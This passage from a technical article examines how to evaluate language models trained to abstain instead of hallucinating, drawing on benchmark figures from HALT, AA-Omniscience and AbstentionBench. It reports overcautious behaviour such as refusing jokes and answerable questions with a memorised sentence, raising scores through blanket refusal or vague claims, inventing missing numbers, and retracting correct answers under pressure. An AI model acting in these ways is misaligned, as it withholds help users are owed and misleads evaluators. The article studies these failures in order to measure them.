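The methods also work well together. RL can't reward refusals that the model never produces, so the failed version of KARL suggests using a short round of training on fixed data to introduce them, then RL to adjust how often the model uses them. Later training stages also improved accuracy in Becker and colleagues' comparison of OLMo 3 checkpoints, though nobody has tested them after Recall Rewrite. Training on new facts should come first. A developer who has to add facts later, for example in a monthly update, should use a method like SEAT or mix in unknown questions, and retest abstention after every update.

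## Checking whether the trained model respects its limits

A model that gives fewer wrong answers after training may know more, guess less often, or say less about everything. The last change makes the model less useful to users, but many common scores improve in all three cases, so a developer needs several metrics to tell what the training did.

### Knowing more, guessing less and saying less

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and declines the other 10. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways training could reduce the wrong answers. The last column is the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't get right.

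| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 10 | 44% | 83% |
| Knows more | 55 | 35 | 10 | 61% | 78% |
| Guesses less | 38 | 20 | 42 | 66% | 32% |
| Says less | 24 | 30 | 46 | 44% | 39% |

The model in the last row declines questions at random. Its hallucination rate falls by more than half, but the share of its answers that are right stays at 44 per cent, which shows that it is no better at recognizing which questions it can answer correctly. That share doesn't distinguish the other two models from each other, so the developer also has to look at the number of right answers, which rises only if the model has learned more or become better at recalling what it had already learned.

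Training can change all of these at once. To measure knowledge separately, the developer can ask every question twice, first allowing the model to decline and then telling it to answer regardless. Accuracy in the second run measures how much the model can recall. Questions that the model declines in the first run but gets right in the second are correct answers lost to caution. Some of these will be lucky guesses, and repeating the second run a few times helps identify them. If the model refuses so habitually that it ignores the instruction to answer, the developer can write the opening words of the answer and let the model continue.

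### Where the gain in FActScore came from

Part of Recall Rewrite's gain in FActScore on biographies, from 34.1 to 76.4, comes from refusals, each of which Becker and colleagues score as 100. The trained model refused 252 of the 500 requests, and 56.2 per cent of the claims in its other biographies had support. These two numbers almost reproduce the score:

(252 × 100 + 248 × 56.2) / 500 = 78.3

The reported figure is two points lower because FActScore weights every biography equally, while the 56.2 per cent pools all the claims, which gives long biographies more weight.

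The same arithmetic can estimate how much of the gain came from refusing. The two middle rows of the table show hypothetical results for the model trained on the reference answers if some of its biographies were replaced with refusals.

| Model | Refusals | Claims supported in the rest | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 36.0% | 36.5 |
| Ordinary SFT, refusing 252 requests at random | 252 | 36.0% | 68.3 |
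| Ordinary SFT, refusing the requests that Recall Rewrite refused | 252 | 48.5% | 74.5 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56.2% | 78.3 |

A model could get about three-quarters of the gain by refusing half the requests at random. Choosing the right requests to refuse adds another 6 points, and making better claims in the remaining biographies adds 4. That last gain looks small partly because the model answers only half the requests. In the biographies it does write, the share of supported claims rose by nearly 8 points, a real improvement but far less than a doubling.

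A fairer score would give a refusal zero points. Subtracting false claims from true ones does this, and gives ordinary SFT about −7.9 per request, UNITcut −2.2 and Recall Rewrite +1.1. Of the three, only Recall Rewrite scores better than a model that refuses everything. But the ranking depends on the penalty for false claims. If each one subtracts half a point instead of a full point, UNITcut leads with 3.9 to Recall Rewrite's 3.1.

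The fact-checker marks generic claims as true, such as that a singer has released several albums, even when the singer's whole biography is invented. It also ignores claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. A model can therefore raise its score by being vague or by making claims that can't be checked, so developers should also report the number of unverifiable claims.

### What constant refusal would score

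A quick way to test any score is to work out what a model that refuses every question would get. On UnknownBench, where half the questions are answerable, this model would have a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, for an F1 of 66.7. Recall Rewrite's F1 is between 68.7 and 69.9 on the three sets, so it barely beats constant refusal, and ordinary SFT scores below constant refusal on two of them. Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate also gives credit for constant refusal.

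Other scores favour answering even when the answer is wrong. One IFEval prompt asks for an essay on the 2000 US presidential election with the title in double angular brackets. The Recall Rewrite model refused, so it failed. The ordinary model's essay wrongly called George W. Bush the incumbent president, but it passed because IFEval checks only the brackets. A developer should therefore also work out what a model that never refuses would score.

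### Completeness compared with what?

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* measures completeness against either a full answer (n_all) or the correct part of the base model's own draft (n_capable), and the choice can change the result greatly. A trained model that keeps every correct fragment of its base model's draft and adds nothing is, by definition, 100 per cent complete under n_capable. The table gives estimates of its completeness under n_all, based on the paper's average fragment counts.

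| Subject | Llama-3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 30% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 54% | 29% |
| Medicine | 84% | 72% |
| Code | 31% | 25% |

The four figures for Llama-3-70B average about 50 per cent. The HALT model trained on all four subjects was 25 per cent complete when measured against full answers, so it kept roughly half of what the drafts got right. The 51 per cent that the paper leaves unexplained may be completeness measured against n_capable.

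Dividing by n_all measures how much of a full answer users get, which is what they care about. Only n_all allows a fair comparison between base models, since n_capable is smaller for weaker models. But n_capable is better for checking whether training removed ability the model already had. When a draft contains nothing correct, though, n_capable is zero and completeness is undefined. This may happen for about half of all biographies with Gemma-2-9B, and abstention matters most in these cases.

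A developer can improve on n_capable by counting the claims in the reference answer for which the base model passes a recall test. For Edla Korvin, this gives four claims instead of three, because the model also passes the test for Uppsala. The reference answer without the two unknown years then has a completeness of 4/4, instead of the impossible 4/3 calculated from the single draft.

### Figures to report together

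No single number can do all of this, so a useful evaluation reports at least the following:

- correctness, with refusals left out of the average
- completeness, against both the full answer and what the base model can recall
- the refusal rate on questions the base model reliably gets right
- the refusal rate on questions it never gets right, and separately on questions nobody could answer
- the same figures for a control that says equally little

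HALT's random trimming is one such control. A version that takes less compute cuts the ordinary model's finished answers to the trained model's average length and replaces randomly chosen answers with refusals until the refusal rates match. Cutting from the end may raise correctness by itself, since biographies usually open with the best-known facts, so the developer should also try deleting claims at random.

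Evaluators should also state which model judged the answers, because readers can't tell how much to trust the verdicts without knowing this. The HALT paper is inconsistent about which model judged its comparison with the base model, giving GPT-5 in the text but GPT-4o-mini in the caption to the results.

### How often released models guess

The best-known current test of this kind comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A question-writing program drew them from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct,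 incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Under this scoring rule, as under Wei and colleagues' three-way reward, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. A model that always refused would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

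The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so accuracy minus the index gives the percentage wrong. If only the index and the hallucination rate h are available, the share right is (index + h) / (1 + h), with both written as fractions. The table uses these formulas to fill in unpublished figures. The GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rows combine scores from Artificial Analysis with hallucination rates from bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). The Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon rows come from two versions of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience* and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

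| Model and setting | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
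| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus but has a much higher hallucination rate, because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, and that group shrank from 64 to 33 per cent of the total. Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly than the older model, but guesses more often when it lacks the answer. Gemini 3 Pro's early lead with 13 points also came mainly from accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. The lowest on the first version of the leaderboard, 1 per cent, was that of MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer and may have declined many that it could.

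Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version because it rarely guesses. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gives about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, so it is the better choice if giving a wrong answer is more than about half as bad as missing a right one. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, though Fable 5.1 might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty. The published figures don't show how many of the declined questions Carbon could have answered, but a run that forced it to answer every question would.

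Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so memorising the public ones probably hasn't helped much.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the models respect their limits. Few users tell a model to answer only when it is confident, and every question in the set has a correct answer. Models may behave differently when a user gives no such instruction or asks something unanswerable.

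### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information. For example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without giving the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of math problems by deleting everything before the final question.

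The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A response counts as abstention if it points out the problem or expresses uncertainty, even if it contains a partial answer. A model that always refused would score 100 per cent, but the datasets also include answerable questions. On most datasets, the models seldom abstained on those. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known mysteries to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

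Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, and abstention fell by 24 per cent on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, which this training is meant to improve. Letting a reasoning model think for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. When a problem lacked numbers needed to solve it, the models often invented them.

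The benchmark also tested public checkpoints from each training stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during SFT and DPO, then declined after RL on tasks with checkable answers, as one would expect when abstaining earns no reward. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since the models' written reasoning often included doubts before a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it when responding. If so, rewarding abstention should help, as it did on factual questions when Wei and colleagues gave wrong answers a lower reward than refusals.

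The tested models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels only 88 per cent of the time. If it errs equally often in both directions, a model that never abstains would appear to abstain 12 per cent of the time, and one that always abstains would appear to do so 88 per cent of the time. Real differences between models would then be about a third larger than the measured ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall without causing many needless abstentions, so evaluations should test models with and without one.

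### New subjects, long conversations and pressure

Abstention learned in one setting may not carry over to another. In the simplest test, a developer with data on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code trains four models, leaving a different subject out of each model's data, and tests each model on the subject it missed. The HALT experiments didn't include this test. Both of Recall Rewrite's factual benchmarks test descriptions of a single person or thing, so they don't show how the model handles a question such as why a war began.

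False premises need their own test because a model that has learned to decline when a name looks obscure may still answer "Which university did Darwin found?", where the name is familiar. Recall Rewrite made Qwen 3 4B worse at separating questions with false premises from sound ones, which fits this explanation. The developer should pair each false-premise question with a sound one about the same subject, such as "Which university did Darwin attend?", and count a success only if the model handles both correctly.

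Long conversations are worth testing because the training data often contains none. Becker and colleagues, for example, used only the first turn of each conversation. Base models tend to continue the pattern of the preceding text, so after ten confident answers the trained model may give another, even if the question is about Korvin's birth year. After a run of refusals, it may refuse a question it can answer. The developer can ask the same question alone, after ten questions that the model can answer, and after ten that it can't, and compare the three responses. The developer can also put a wrong guess into the model's earlier replies and check whether the model repeats it as fact.

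Users also press for answers, for example by saying that a form requires a year, demanding a single number with no explanation, or insisting that the model gave the answer yesterday. If a user asks for a guess, the model can reasonably give one, clearly labeled as a guess. It fails if it says it doesn't know a date and then states one as fact when pressed. The developer should also reply "Are you sure?" to correct answers, because a model that withdraws them has learned to give way to pressure, which is no better than guessing.

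### Signs of each failure

| Failure | What the results look like | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | Refusals rise about equally on known and unknown questions | Ask for facts that the base model got right every time |
| Memorised refusal phrase | The same sentence appears whatever the question, even when it makes no sense | Put the answer in the prompt, then ask for it |
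| Confident error outside the training subjects | The model declines often in familiar subjects but rarely in a new one, where its answers are often wrong | Leave that subject out of training and test on it |
| Refusal of creative tasks | The model claims to lack information when asked for a joke or a poem | Use prompts that need no facts, and count every such refusal as an error |

When the Recall Rewrite model refused to write jokes and raps, it opened with a memorised sentence from its training data about insufficient information. Varying the wording of that sentence in the training data would make the refusals sound more natural but no more appropriate. It would also make them harder to count by searching for a phrase, so the developer would need a judge to find them.

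One way to test whether a refusal is a memorised phrase is to state in the prompt that Korvin died in 1940 and then ask when she died. The model no longer needs to recall the date, so if it still declines, it is reacting to the obscure name or to the form of the question.

### Who pays for a withheld answer

When a model withholds a correct answer, most of the harm falls on the user. A false answer can lead to complaints, bad publicity or a lawsuit, so the developer has reason to worry about it. A withheld answer usually goes unnoticed, because the user never learns that the model could have helped. Commercial pressure encourages developers to make models answer everything, but a developer who measures only false claims will still tend to make the model too cautious.

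The threshold rule gives a threshold of 75 per cent if a false claim is three times as bad for the user as a missing true one. A developer who treats the missing claim as only a third as bad as it really is will set the threshold at 90 per cent. Users then lose every claim between the two thresholds, although they would have been better off with them.

The loss from refusals also varies by subject and by user. In Becker and colleagues' tests, the Recall Rewrite model refused to write biographies of 252 people. The ordinary SFT model's answer was mostly correct for only one of them, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On WildHalu, which covers a wider range of subjects, the ordinary model's answer was mostly correct for 8 of the 55 refusals, including the one about the blood thinner Lovenox. A pharmacist can look Lovenox up in a minute, but a patient at home may have more trouble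 or may turn to a less reliable source.

People who ask about poorly documented places or small languages will probably be refused more often, since models recall obscure facts less reliably. Many of these refusals will be justified, but a single average can hide the ones that aren't. A developer can find them by counting, for each subject and language, the refused questions that the model answers correctly in the forced run. Where the count is high, the model could give the parts it knows, or offer a guess labelled as one, and let the user decide whether to check it.
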